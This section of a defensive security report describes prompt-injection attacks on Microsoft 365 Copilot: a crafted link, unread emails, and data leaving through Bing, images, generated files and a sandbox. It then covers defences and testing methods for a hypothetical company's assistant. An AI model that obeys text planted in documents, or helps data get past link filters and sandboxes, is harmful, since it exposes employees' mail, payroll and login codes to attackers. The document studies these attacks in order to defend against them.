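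### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak*, which the security company Varonis published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack that stole similar data to EchoLeak, but its instructions came from a link rather than an archived file. The link went to Microsoft's own website and opened Copilot's company search with a query already filled in. Copilot treated the query as instructions from the user. After one click, it could search the victim's mail, calendar and files and send what it found to the attacker, including one-time login codes.

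Copilot treated text that an attacker had put in a link as the user's own words, so marking archived documents as untrusted would not have stopped the attack. The attack also used two older kinds of web flaw. Copilot's answers went through a safety step only after the browser had begun to display them, and the approved sites again included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address, this time the search engine Bing. Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three weaknesses.

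Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw as critical, reports that Microsoft has fully mitigated it and records no exploitation. The advisory's CVSS score was only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click and the attacker could read data but not change it. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 7.5. The scores are a poor measure of what Hallam would lose, because an attacker who can read the restructuring memo doesn't need to alter it.

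### ReLeak

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an attacker a continuing connection to an employee's Copilot session, letting the attacker ask further questions and read the replies. By then the EchoLeak team, which had become Cato AI Labs after the network company Cato bought Aim, was already reporting new flaws.

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. They started as EchoLeak had, with an email that the victim never opened and Copilot later retrieved. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three. The attacks differed in how the data got out:

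- Images: the browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Bing passed the data to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
- Generated files: Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with confidential data, and Microsoft's background processing followed it. Microsoft fixed this on 11 November.
- Code: Copilot can run small programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have no network connection. The researchers got a program to send data out directly. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September.

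Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report on a Russian security news site, adds that data from the generated files left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Nothing on the employee's screen would have shown this. Microsoft had promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. That flaw scored 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4, and Antipov found no confirmed public scores for the other two.

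Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft finished repairing them almost three months after the last report. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the instructions were | An email | A link | An email |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click once | Ask Copilot a question |
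| CVSS score | 9.3 | 6.5 or 7.5 | 8.6 for the code flaw |
| Fixed | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 | September to November 2026 |
| Known exploitation | None | None | None |

The companies' reports that they know of no attacks are reassuring but not conclusive. An attack that looks like an ordinary question followed by an ordinary image is hard to notice afterwards, so the companies may have missed one.

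The cases suggest that repairs closed particular routes without removing the weakness. Microsoft had dealt with SearchLeak by early June, but in the following months Cato found another route through Bing, this one requiring no click. The other two ReLeak attacks used features added to Copilot, file creation and code execution. Faisal quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made."

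### Detecting instructions before the model reads them

A detector scans each document before the model reads it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. This stops crude attacks with little effort, but an attack can still get through if it looks different from those the detector was trained to recognise.

The EchoLeak email avoided detection because it was worded like a request to the employee rather than to a machine, and company mail is full of such requests. Ravia also points out that detectors need to learn from many real examples, but few exist, and that attacks vary endlessly in subject, tone and language. Ravia still considers detection possible, though inherently difficult.

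False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose Hallam gets 100,000 emails a year from outside, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It will probably catch all ten but also flag about 1,000 harmless emails. If the software hides flagged emails from the assistant, the buyer may miss a supplier's warning about late castings because the email included the words "please forward this to your planning team".

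### Marking text by its origin

The software can identify the supplier's email as external and pass that information to the model. Reddy and Gujral propose wrapping such text in labels and instructing the model never to follow commands between them. The labels can be reliable because ordinary software applies them, but the model may not always follow the instruction.

They also suggest a stricter version, in which the system never puts outside mail into the same text as internal documents. The payroll would then never be in the text that contained the supplier's instructions. But the assistant could not compare the supplier's quotation with Hallam's contract, which is the sort of help a buyer wants. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's fixes added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some settings.

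It is also easy to lose track of where text came from. If the buyer pastes the quotation into a project file, the supplier's paragraph becomes part of a document that a Hallam employee created. Eve's report never had an outside label. Labeling outside text therefore does nothing against an insider, and it protects against outsiders only as long as the label stays with their text when someone copies it into another file.

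### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by who gave them, much as Anthropic's constitution does. The deploying company's instructions come first and the user's come second, while text in a retrieved document has no authority. Unlike a detector, a model trained this way can use the context, such as the fact that the buyer asked about a contract and the supplier's paragraph contains instructions on what to reply.

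This makes the model less likely to obey, but there is no set of inputs for which it guarantees refusal. Developers publish test results in a system card, the document that describes a new model and its safety tests. A single resistance figure can be misleading unless it comes with several other facts:

- The number of attempts. If 0.5% of single attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success.
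- Whether the attackers adapted. A fixed list of old attacks is easier to resist than people or programs that study each refusal and try again.
- Where the instructions were. Results for web pages or code may not carry over to a mailbox.
- Which defences were running. A model may do better inside its developer's own product, with a detector in front of it, than in an assistant that Hallam builds.
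- What counted as success. A test that counts only forbidden actions, such as sending a file, will miss an answer that wrongly says "2028".

The last point matters most for an assistant that only answers questions. It takes few actions, so it could do well on such a test and still repeat whatever a supplier tells it to.

### Restricting the ways out

A company can accept that some injections will succeed and try to keep the data from leaving, using link filters, lists of approved sites and sandboxes. These controls don't depend on the model's judgement, so if they cover every way the data could leave, they prevent theft even when the model follows the injected instructions.

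Blocking every route by which data can leave is the difficult part. A list of approved sites is only as safe as the least secure service on it, and EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack all sent data out through an approved service that fetched outside addresses. Varonis advises companies to review their lists for such services. It also recommends making each piece of an answer safe before the browser displays it, rather than after the model has finished writing. The generated files in ReLeak were a harder problem, because few people would expect a saved spreadsheet to leak data.

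New features add ways for private data to leave the company. If Hallam lets its assistant book meetings, an invitation to an outside guest can carry that data. Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which the meeting date encodes a revenue figure. The company has to review how data can leave every time the assistant gains an ability.

### Designs that limit what a document can do

A more ambitious approach tracks where information came from and lets ordinary software decide what may happen to it. This is information-flow control. Every document carries two labels, one for who may read it and one for how far the company trusts it. Anything the assistant produces from documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ inherits the strictest of their labels:

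readers(*a*) = readers(*d*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*d*ₙ)

trust(*a*) = min(trust(*d*₁), …, trust(*d*ₙ))

The software then releases information only if every recipient is among its permitted readers, and it performs an action only if the trust label is high enough. Suppose the supplier's email gets the model to put a salary into an image address. Only the personnel department may read the payroll, and the image request would go to a stranger's server, so the software doesn't send it, however persuasive the email was. The rule about readers works like participant-aware access control, except that it must also treat a web server as a recipient.

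The trust rule soon becomes a nuisance because most of the buyer's work involves suppliers, and if even one supplier's email contributes to an answer, the whole answer is trusted only as much as that email. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say that the effort of managing labels has kept systems of this kind out of practical use, and that even a formally verified system relies on people to set the permissions correctly.

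CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere published in 2025, avoids some of this by dividing the work between two models. Suppose the buyer says, "Send the castings supplier our order total for November."

1. The first model sees only the buyer's request. It writes a short program: find the November orders, add them up, look up the supplier's address and send the total.
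2. The second model reads the retrieved documents and extracts the values that the program needs. It has no tools, so it cannot send or open anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks the company's policy before each action.

A hidden instruction to attach the payroll has no effect on the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the instruction. An attacker could still try to corrupt a value, for example by getting the second model to extract the wrong address. Hallam can block that with a policy that accepts addresses only from its own supplier directory.

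This design is less flexible than the search loop that Suresh and colleagues built, because documents can no longer influence the plan. The first model can prepare for some possibilities, such as two conflicting figures, but not for everything a document might reveal.

### Do only deterministic controls suffice?

Some security researchers argue that defences based on a model's judgement can never be enough. A deterministic control is one that applies a fixed rule, so that the same input always gets the same result. The argument runs as follows:

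1. Every detector, and every model trained to resist, fails against some share of attacks.
2. An attacker can try as often as necessary.
3. With enough attempts, one will therefore succeed.
4. A deterministic control stops every attack that its rule covers.
5. So where one success is too many, only deterministic controls suffice.

The arithmetic behind the third step is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

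1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts and 63% after 100.

Nobody has shown a detector that catches every hidden instruction. Microsoft's failed in EchoLeak and, after a year of changes, failed again in ReLeak.

Anyone can subscribe to the same product Hallam uses, rehearse an attack there and send Hallam only the version that works. Making endless attempts on Hallam itself would be harder, because an outsider can't see whether the assistant retrieved an email, learns nothing from a failure and has to wait for someone to ask a suitable question. A hundred odd emails from one sender might also attract attention. Rehearsing is also getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts. Attackers can use similar agents.

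Attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a detector misses 1% of test attacks because it cannot read one kind of attachment. An attacker who uses that kind would succeed on the first attempt, while one who never uses it could fail a thousand times. An attacker who learns from refusals will do better than the formula predicts.

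The argument also leaves out the several stages an attack has to get through. It must pass the detector, turn up in a search, get the model to follow its instructions and send data out. If each stage gave it a 10% chance, a complete attempt would succeed once in 10,000 tries, and the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries would be about 10%. These odds are a good reason to keep imperfect defences, but they are less reassuring against a skilled attacker, who works on the stages one at a time. EchoLeak's discoverers did this and got through every stage.

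The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a control is sufficient because it is deterministic. The link filter, the list of approved sites and the sandbox were all meant to enforce fixed rules, and all three failed. In some cases the rule did not cover the route the researchers found, and the sandbox software did not work as documented. A deterministic control is certain to stop only the attacks its designers thought of, and only if they built it correctly.

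Deterministic controls still have the advantage that people can inspect them. An engineer can list the services that fetch outside addresses and permanently remove them, but nobody can list all the sentences that would make a model follow a hidden instruction. It seems right to require fixed rules wherever private data could leak or the assistant could take actions, and to use detection and training to reduce the number of attacks that reach those rules. For a canteen assistant with no private data, training alone may well be enough.

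### False statements that only change the answer

The designs with the strongest guarantees protect actions and secrets, but Hallam's supplier wants to change an answer. If the buyer asks when the contract can end, a CaMeL-style system correctly plans to find the relevant documents, extract the date and show it to the buyer. The second model then reads the supplier's email and extracts "2028". The system has followed its plan and leaked no data, but the buyer gets the wrong date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that it does not stop attacks that only change what a summary says.

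Hallam could use a fixed rule for this as well, by deciding which documents may answer which questions. Let *T* be the documents that the company accepts as authorities on contract dates, such as signed contracts and their amendments. The rule is that for any two archives *D* and *D*′,

if *D*(*u*) ∩ *T* = *D*′(*u*) ∩ *T*, then *A*(*u*, *q*, *D*) = *A*(*u*, *q*, *D*′)

This rule has the same form as the access rule, but it excludes documents the company doesn't trust rather than documents the asker may not open. If the supplier's email is outside *T*, adding it to the archive cannot change the answer, whether it contains an instruction or only a lie. The software can enforce this by searching only *T* when someone asks about contract dates.

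The rule works only for questions that have recognised authorities. If the buyer asks what price the supplier quoted, the answer has to come from the supplier's email, and the same email may contain the false paragraph. The assistant can at least name the source of each claim it repeats. "The supplier's email says the contract runs until 2028" is true even though the contract has a different end date, and the buyer then knows to check the contract. But unless a fixed rule requires this attribution, the assistant has to choose to include it, and an injected instruction may tell it not to.

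The rule also shifts the source of risk to the people who can write to *T*. An employee like Eve who can save files in the contracts folder can still plant a false amendment there, and the assistant will treat it as an authority. Hallam can require a second person to approve each new document before the assistant treats it as one. This would stop Eve from acting alone and keep out the rejected draft, which nobody approved.

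## How to test for each failure before deployment

Hallam can find many of these failures before its staff do by testing the assistant on a copy of its archive. The copy should go through the same connectors and index as the original and keep its permissions, dates and duplicates, because many of the failures start there. Testers need accounts that match real jobs, such as buyer, painter and personnel officer.

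Testers also need a record of the passages the model received for each answer. Narita, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the 'Impracticality' of RAG* that a single accuracy score can't show whether the search missed the evidence or the model misread it. For one of their 100 questions about real business documents, the right page was easy to find, but the answer was in a small part of a complicated figure.

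| Failure | What testers plant or change | Who asks | What they score | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access rule | A payroll file that is present, altered or absent | A buyer who may not open it and a personnel officer who may | Retrieved passages and differences between answers | The file makes no difference to the buyer's answers, but does to the officer's |
| Oversharing | Invented secrets in folders open to all staff | Ordinary staff with ordinary questions | Secrets revealed and useful facts delivered | No serious secret gets out, and the answers stay useful |
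| Old and conflicting records | Pairs of documents whose status the testers know | Staff who may read both | Documents found, rule stated, conflict reported | The right rule for the date in question, and a warning about real conflicts |
| Overconfidence | Needed documents, which they remove one by one | Staff who may read all of them | Whether the claims weaken as the evidence shrinks | No unsupported claim, and few needless refusals |
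| Indirect prompt injection | Harmless instructions in each kind of source | Staff whose questions retrieve that source | Whether the model obeyed and whether data left | No data leaves, and the assistant follows no planted instruction |

Hallam should set its pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose marks that its assistant can reach.

### Matching the measure to the claim

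A test can show that a defence works without showing that it protects what the company cares about. In their October 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues sorted 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems by what each mainly measured. Only 21 (17.8%) measured disclosure, meaning whether protected content reached a user or an attacker could reconstruct it. Another 47 measured resistance to attacks such as poisoning, or whether the system credited the right sources, and 26 measured whether the system blocked access. Eighteen measured whether the owner of a document collection could detect that someone had used it. The other six reported mathematical bounds or statistical stand-ins for leakage.

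The tests were also weak. The attacker could ask only one question in 51 papers, asked none in 25, and could use earlier replies to choose the next question in only 11. Most papers used public question sets that contain few secrets. These weaknesses make it hard to interpret the better protection that 108 papers (92%) reported.

Liu and colleagues then ran their own experiment on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. People wrote questions about three facts in each document, which the attacker did not see. An automated attacker could ask Qwen3 8B, a small open model, three questions, adapting each to the earlier replies. A guard deleted any run of eight words that matched the protected text.

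Without the guard, the attacker obtained a copied passage in 72.5% of cases, including disguised text that it could decode. The guard cut this to zero, but the attacker still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts, compared with 60% without the guard. It had recovered only 3.3% after one question and 5% after two, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

The 48.3% figure comes from 40 documents and has a 95% interval of 37% to 61%. The texts were public, so the model may have already known some of the facts, whereas it would not already know Hallam's payroll. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen at a company, but it is enough to show that a lack of copied text isn't evidence that the information stayed secret.

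A test has to measure what the company wants to claim. Hallam can count copied text to support a claim that its assistant doesn't quote the payroll, but to claim that a buyer can't learn what the foundry manager earns, it needs testers to try to find out by asking several questions.

### Access: change a file that the asker can't open

Under the access rule, a locked file must not affect the answer. Hallam can test this with three versions of the index: one with the payroll, one with different salaries and one without the payroll. A buyer asks all three the same questions, such as what the foundry manager earns.

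The altered salaries should be plausible, and the file should keep its length. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, tested whether one part of a reasoning system was influenced by another part's private notes. Planting nonsense in the notes revealed nothing, because the model never repeated it, even when the notes were visible. An assistant might fail to mention a salary of a billion pounds for the same reason. Swapping in realistic notes from another problem showed influence in 54.4% of tests when the notes were visible and 13.6% when they were masked. Notes of a different length distorted the results until Lorup matched the lengths.

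The testers should compare the retrieved passages first. If the model receives exactly the same text from all three versions and didn't learn the payroll in training, the payroll can't have affected its answer. If a vendor doesn't show the passages, the testers have to compare answers, which also vary for other reasons. When Liu and colleagues changed only how they grouped and ordered the requests, 6 to 19% of results changed, depending on the model.

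Each question therefore needs perhaps 20 repeats per version. Suppose the assistant mentions a file it can't show in six of 20 answers when the payroll exists, and in none of 20 when it doesn't. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so Hallam should look for a leak. With 50 different questions, one such split is likely to occur by chance, and repeating that question will show whether it did.

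The personnel officer asks the same questions as the buyer. If the officer's answers don't change when the salaries change, the search isn't finding the payroll, so the buyer's clean result doesn't show that the permissions work.

Next, the testers remove the officer's access, ask about pay every few minutes and record when the answers stop. They should repeat this for every way of losing access, because the delays can differ greatly. For example, a preview version of Microsoft's Azure index for its file-sharing system, SharePoint, picks up a change to a file's own permissions at the next successful run. But if an administrator changes the permissions of a site or folder from which files inherit theirs, the index keeps the old ones until someone orders a refresh. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a service that works out a user's groups from data it copied earlier, so there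 may also be a delay after someone is removed from a group.

A bug can make the delay between revoking access and hiding a file much longer. The search company Mindbreeze (2021) warned customers that files could stay visible in its search after an administrator had reduced a user's rights, even after the index had checked for changes. Revoking a test user's access and timing how long the files stayed visible would have exposed this bug.

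Hallam passes if every kind of change takes effect within the time limit it set in advance. Microsoft engineers who built such an index advise telling the people affected how long the delay will be. Testers should also reopen an old conversation, because it may still contain passages from before the change.

### Oversharing: ask ordinary questions as ordinary staff

The asker is allowed to open every document in this test, so it needs a different design. The testers invent secrets and save them in places where staff actually misfile things. They might put a plan to close a made-up department in a project folder, and a note about a made-up employee's illness on a shared drive. They can also plant several documents that are harmless alone but reveal a closure when read together.

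Testers then ask questions that staff ask every day, such as a painter asking what to plan for next quarter or a buyer asking for some background on a colleague before a meeting. Asking for "confidential job cuts" would show only what a prying employee can find.

The testers write down in advance who should not learn each planted secret. If a real secret turns up, its owner decides who should know it, and Hallam corrects the permissions at once.

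Testers should count the facts an answer reveals instead of matching words. When Liu and colleagues searched answers for the exact hidden fact, they detected only 52% of the leaks that human raters identified. Testers should also add up what the assistant reveals to each account over a whole conversation. *LeakDojo* (2026) similarly measures the share of distinct passages that an attacker has extracted after a series of questions.

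As in CI-Work, the testers should score answers for useful content as well as leaks. Hallam might require that no account receive a planted secret about jobs, pay or health, and that answers still contain at least 90% of the facts the asker needed.

### Old and conflicting records: plant pairs

To test whether an assistant answers from superseded documents, testers can invent 30 rules and plant a current and a superseded version of each. If the current version is always the newest file, an assistant that always picks the newest file will pass. Some rules therefore also need a later draft that the directors rejected, or a copy of the superseded version with a later date. A few should be rules that the directors changed and then restored.

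Shen and colleagues planted their pairs of policies in two ways. In some runs, they marked the old policy as revoked in the system's data. In others, they supplied only ordinary text, so the system had to work out that the old policy no longer applied. Hallam should test both ways, because few of its files are marked with a status.

Shen and colleagues also scored the search and the agent's action separately, which exposed different faults. One system might never record that a policy was revoked, another might record it but not pass that information to the application, and a third might pass it on but still return the old policy. Some systems also behaved differently from their documentation, so reading a vendor's description can't replace testing.

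Testers ask what each rule is now, what it was on an earlier date and whether an exception applies. They record whether the model received the right document and whether its answer gave the right rule. Checking only that the answer matches a retrieved passage would miss outdated rules, since LayerRAG-Bench found many answers that were supported by the retrieved text but wrong.

To test how an assistant handles conflicts, testers plant documents that disagree when neither is an update of the other, such as two revenue reports with different figures. They sometimes add five copies of the wrong one. A measure such as ConflictScore can help find answers that give only one side. Testers should also include pairs that agree, or that differ only because they count different things, and count the assistant's needless warnings about conflicts.

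Hallam might require the assistant to give the right rule on every question about contracts. It might also require the assistant to warn about at least nine in ten pairs that conflict and no more than one in 20 pairs that agree. Khatri and colleagues' results on web searches suggest that an assistant would struggle to meet that standard without recorded explanations.

### Overconfidence: take the evidence away

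Five supplier contracts end before April. The testers ask the assistant to list them while all five are in the index, then remove one contract at a time, repeating the request after each removal, until none is left.

If the assistant is given all five contracts that end before April, it should list them. If it is given only four, it can't know that another exists, so it passes if it says "I found four" and fails if it says "only four contracts end before April." If it is given none, "I found none" passes and "there are none" fails. Claims about how many contracts exist are acceptable only if the software has read a complete register.

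Removing a passage removes evidence, but it also shortens the model's input and can shift the position of the remaining text, and the model may react to either change. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) reports a sample in which deletions shortened the input by about 451 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The researchers control for both changes by putting other text of the same length in the same place. Hallam can do that when it edits the passages directly. When it deletes a whole document from the index, the search will usually return the next-best passage instead, as it would in real use.

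The testers also have to remove every copy and summary of the fifth contract. If the assistant still lists it, the testers have probably missed an email that mentions it.

Some test questions should have no answer in the archive. Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) generated such questions automatically in *RAG-TESTER*. One was about the main functions of the human respiratory system, and the search returned a passage about managing watersheds. The model gave a sensible answer from its training, although it had been instructed to say when it lacked the information. It is fair to count this as a failure, but a question so far from the documents reveals little about how the model handles a company's private facts. A more informative test uses a question close to what the documents cover, such as one about the early-exit fee in a contract that sets only a notice period.

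To pass, the assistant must never claim more than the remaining documents support. It should also refuse no more than, say, 5% of the questions for which all the evidence is available.

### Injection: plant a harmless instruction in every kind of source

Testers plant a harmless instruction everywhere the assistant reads, including an outside email, an attachment, a calendar invitation, a chat, a spreadsheet comment and a page that the assistant fetches live. The instruction might tell the assistant to end any answer about castings with the reference number HP-4471. Testers use a different number in each source so they can tell which instruction the assistant followed. A request that looks like ordinary business is a better test than an absurd one, because a model might ignore the absurd request but follow a more believable one.

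The number shows only that the model obeyed. To test for false answers, the testers plant a wrong contract date and check whether the assistant repeats it as fact. To test for data theft, they plant a request to load an image from one of Hallam's own servers, with a made-up secret in the image's address. If the secret reaches the server, real data could have leaked the same way.

If the search never retrieves a planted document, the test doesn't show how the model responds to the instruction in it. Testers therefore need to count only the questions for which the model received the planted document. They should separately report how many planted documents the search missed, because a poor search protects the model only by accident, and improving the search would remove that protection.

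A planted document can also spoil an answer by displacing a good one from the retrieved passages. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) raised the number of retrieved passages from five to six when testing a planted document, so that the document displaced nothing and the test measured only the effect of its text. Hallam should also run the test with the usual five, because a real attacker benefits from both effects.

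The test should also include legitimate instructions, such as how to submit the absence form, so that Hallam can see whether a new defence stops the assistant from explaining them.

The controls around the model need a test that doesn't depend on whether the model follows the planted instruction. If Hallam built the assistant itself, it can replace the model with a short program that always follows the instruction. The link filter, the list of approved sites and the sandbox then have to stop the data from leaking on their own. If data still gets out, the failure is serious even if the real model ignored every planted instruction.

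### What official advice asks for

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to assume that some prompt injections will succeed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the centre in December 2025, David C warns that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix.

The post advises developers to use fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do. It endorses the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Hallam can test this by having the buyer ask a question that retrieves the supplier's email, then checking that the assistant can no longer open the contracts folder or send a message.

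David C also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a tool may give early warning. A test should therefore check whether anyone at Hallam notices the planted attacks.

The post offers guidance but doesn't specify a number of trials or a pass mark. Its firmest advice is that a language model may be the wrong tool if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk. Microsoft's documentation for its preview index also makes customers responsible for reviewing and testing what they build.

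### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose Hallam runs 300 independent trials and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The bound for 300 trials is 1%. If staff ask 5,000 questions a day, a 1% failure rate means 50 failures a day. Hallam would need about 15,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day. The actual rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test can't show that.

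The 3/n shortcut slightly overstates the upper bound for small samples. For example, none of the 15 papers on copyright or ownership in Liu and colleagues' survey mainly measured copied text in answers. The shortcut puts the upper bound on the share that do at 3/15, or 20%, while the exact bound is 18.1%.

The bound applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Three hundred questions about the canteen don't measure how often the assistant fails on questions about contracts, so the testers should use questions that staff really ask and report each kind of failure separately.

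The trials also have to be independent, and reworded questions are not. If the assistant can find the amendment, it will probably answer ten versions of the notice question correctly, and if the amendment is missing from the index, it will probably get all ten wrong. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a set is worth with

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of wordings per fact and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. For 30 facts with ten wordings each, this gives:

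| Agreement between wordings (ρ) | Effective trials | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

A run without failures gives no information about ρ, so it is more cautious to count facts instead of wordings. Lorup similarly warns that ordinary intervals may understate the uncertainty in 13,734 comparisons, because they shared tasks and other features. Maiztegui and colleagues reduced the overlap between questions by splitting each document into sections and using each section for only one question. Rewording questions is still a good way to find failures, because some wordings will confuse the search.

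The calculation is even less informative for attacks. If 300 known attacks fail, the bound applies only to attacks of that kind, and someone who studies how the assistant refuses may write a different kind that works.

Hallam should give skilled testers, or an AI agent, a fixed amount of time to break the assistant, and have them try new attacks after each refusal. "Two testers who knew the system failed to get any data out in two weeks" is a limited claim, but readers learn more from it than from "the assistant blocked 300 attacks".

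### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Reading 15,000 answers would take people too long, so testers often have a language model mark them, but the model also makes mistakes. Maiztegui and colleagues ran 72,000 tests, and a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, marked 21,633 answers as failures. To check its marking, they had four larger models vote on 382 of the failures it had reported for their method and a simpler one. The vote confirmed 80.6%, so about one in five reported failures may have been false alarms. The researchers did not check for failures that GPT-4.1 Nano had missed.

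Two rates describe such a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical researchers have long used for imperfect tests:

true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

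Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 12% of answers. The corrected failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8%. Among 1,000 answers, the judge correctly flags about 74 of 82 real failures and wrongly flags about 46 of 918 good answers, for a total of 120.

People have to label some answers to estimate the judge's two rates, and a small sample leaves both uncertain. If Hallam's staff label 100 failures and 100 good answers, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 13% in this example. Having the judge mark thousands more answers would narrow the interval only slightly. Labelling more good answers would help most, because the main uncertainty is how often the judge flags them by mistake.

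A judge's errors can also make one assistant look better than another. Suppose two assistants both fail 8% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. If its specificity is 95% on one assistant's answers and 99% on the other's, it will report failure rates of 11.8% and 8.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises testers to report whether they measured the judge's errors separately for each model, and warns against using one set of error rates for both models when the judge performs differently on them.

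### Synthetic archives and real ones

Testers who invent an archive know the correct answers, such as which policy is in force, and don't risk exposing anyone's real salary. But invented documents tend to be tidier than real ones. Maiztegui and colleagues tested assistants on 30 model-generated PDFs and 30 real ones with varied layouts, and found more failures with the real ones. Even their best combination of models failed 16.9% of the tests. The researchers also searched each document separately, so the assistants never had to find the right document in a large archive, which is much of Hallam's difficulty.

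A real archive has jargon, forgotten copies and wrong permissions, but nobody knows the right answer to every question about it. Hallam can plant documents in a copy of its archive, so that it knows the answers to questions about those documents and can test the assistant among realistic files. The planted files should look like Hallam's own, with missing dates and unhelpful names. If each one has a neat status line at the top, the test will measure how the assistant handles files unlike Hallam's. Staff can add real questions from their work, each with the document that answers it.

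The copy contains the real payroll, so Hallam has to protect it as carefully as the original and delete it afterwards. The testers should also try damaging the copy on purpose. In one test, Liu and colleagues removed the permission labels from some locked documents. The four models copied text from between 9.4% and 12.5% of the locked documents when the system treated unlabelled documents as open. They copied nothing when it treated unlabelled documents as locked, though they answered ordinary questions slightly less well.

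### When one fix causes another failure

A change that cures one failure can easily cause another:

| Fix | What it improves | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict more folders | Fewer overshared files | The buyer can't see the inspection reports and hears that there are no problems |
| Rank recent files higher | Fewer old rules | The rejected draft comes first |
| Merge near-duplicates | Copies no longer look like agreement | The one version with a different figure disappears |
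| Tell the model to abstain more | Fewer invented answers | More refusals when the answer is there |
| Make the injection detector stricter | Fewer hidden instructions | A supplier's real warning about late castings disappears |

Defences can greatly reduce the quality of answers and search results. One defence in Liu and colleagues' survey reduced copying by dropping passages according to how closely they matched the question, but it also cut a score for how well answers matched the correct ones from 0.39 to 0.13. Another, which anonymised names and other details, could make the search miss up to 35% of the relevant passages it had found before.

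Hallam should therefore rerun every test after each fix, including those the assistant has already passed. It should also keep some questions back until the end. If engineers adjust the assistant to the same 300 questions for a month, a perfect score will mainly reflect how well they fitted it to those questions.

### Releasing in stages and testing again

A pilot reveals failures that nobody thought to plant. Hallam could start with 20 people in purchasing, a reviewed set of contracts and no outside mail. It could then admit more staff, add the mailboxes and only later let the assistant send anything. Adding one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause when something goes wrong.

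A pilot this size can miss rare failures. If 20 people each ask ten questions a day, they will ask about 4,400 in a month of 22 working days. A failure that affects one question in 5,000 has only about a 59% chance of appearing at least once, and someone still has to notice it. The buyer who hears "30 days" has no reason to complain. Hallam therefore needs to check a random sample of pilot answers against the documents, as well as collecting complaints. The logs will contain confidential text and need their own access controls.

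Hallam should decide before the pilot which failures would stop it. Showing one salary to the wrong person might be enough to switch the assistant off, while a few needless refusals could be fixed in the next update.

Passing once doesn't cover a system that later changes:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New language model or new instructions to it | All of them |
| New embedding model, reranker or way of splitting documents | All of them, because different passages will reach the model |
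| New connector or kind of source | Access, revocation, oversharing and injection |
| Reorganised folders or groups | Access, revocation and oversharing |
| New ability, such as sending mail or running code | Injection, with every new way for data to leave |
| Large import of old files | Oversharing, and old and conflicting records |
| New judge model | The judge's error rates, on answers that people have labelled |

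A vendor can also change a model or a search setting without any action by the customer. Hallam can check for this by running a small set of planted questions every night from test accounts. If the assistant ignores the reference number in the outside email on Monday but adds it to an answer on Tuesday, Hallam can disconnect the mailboxes while it finds out what changed.
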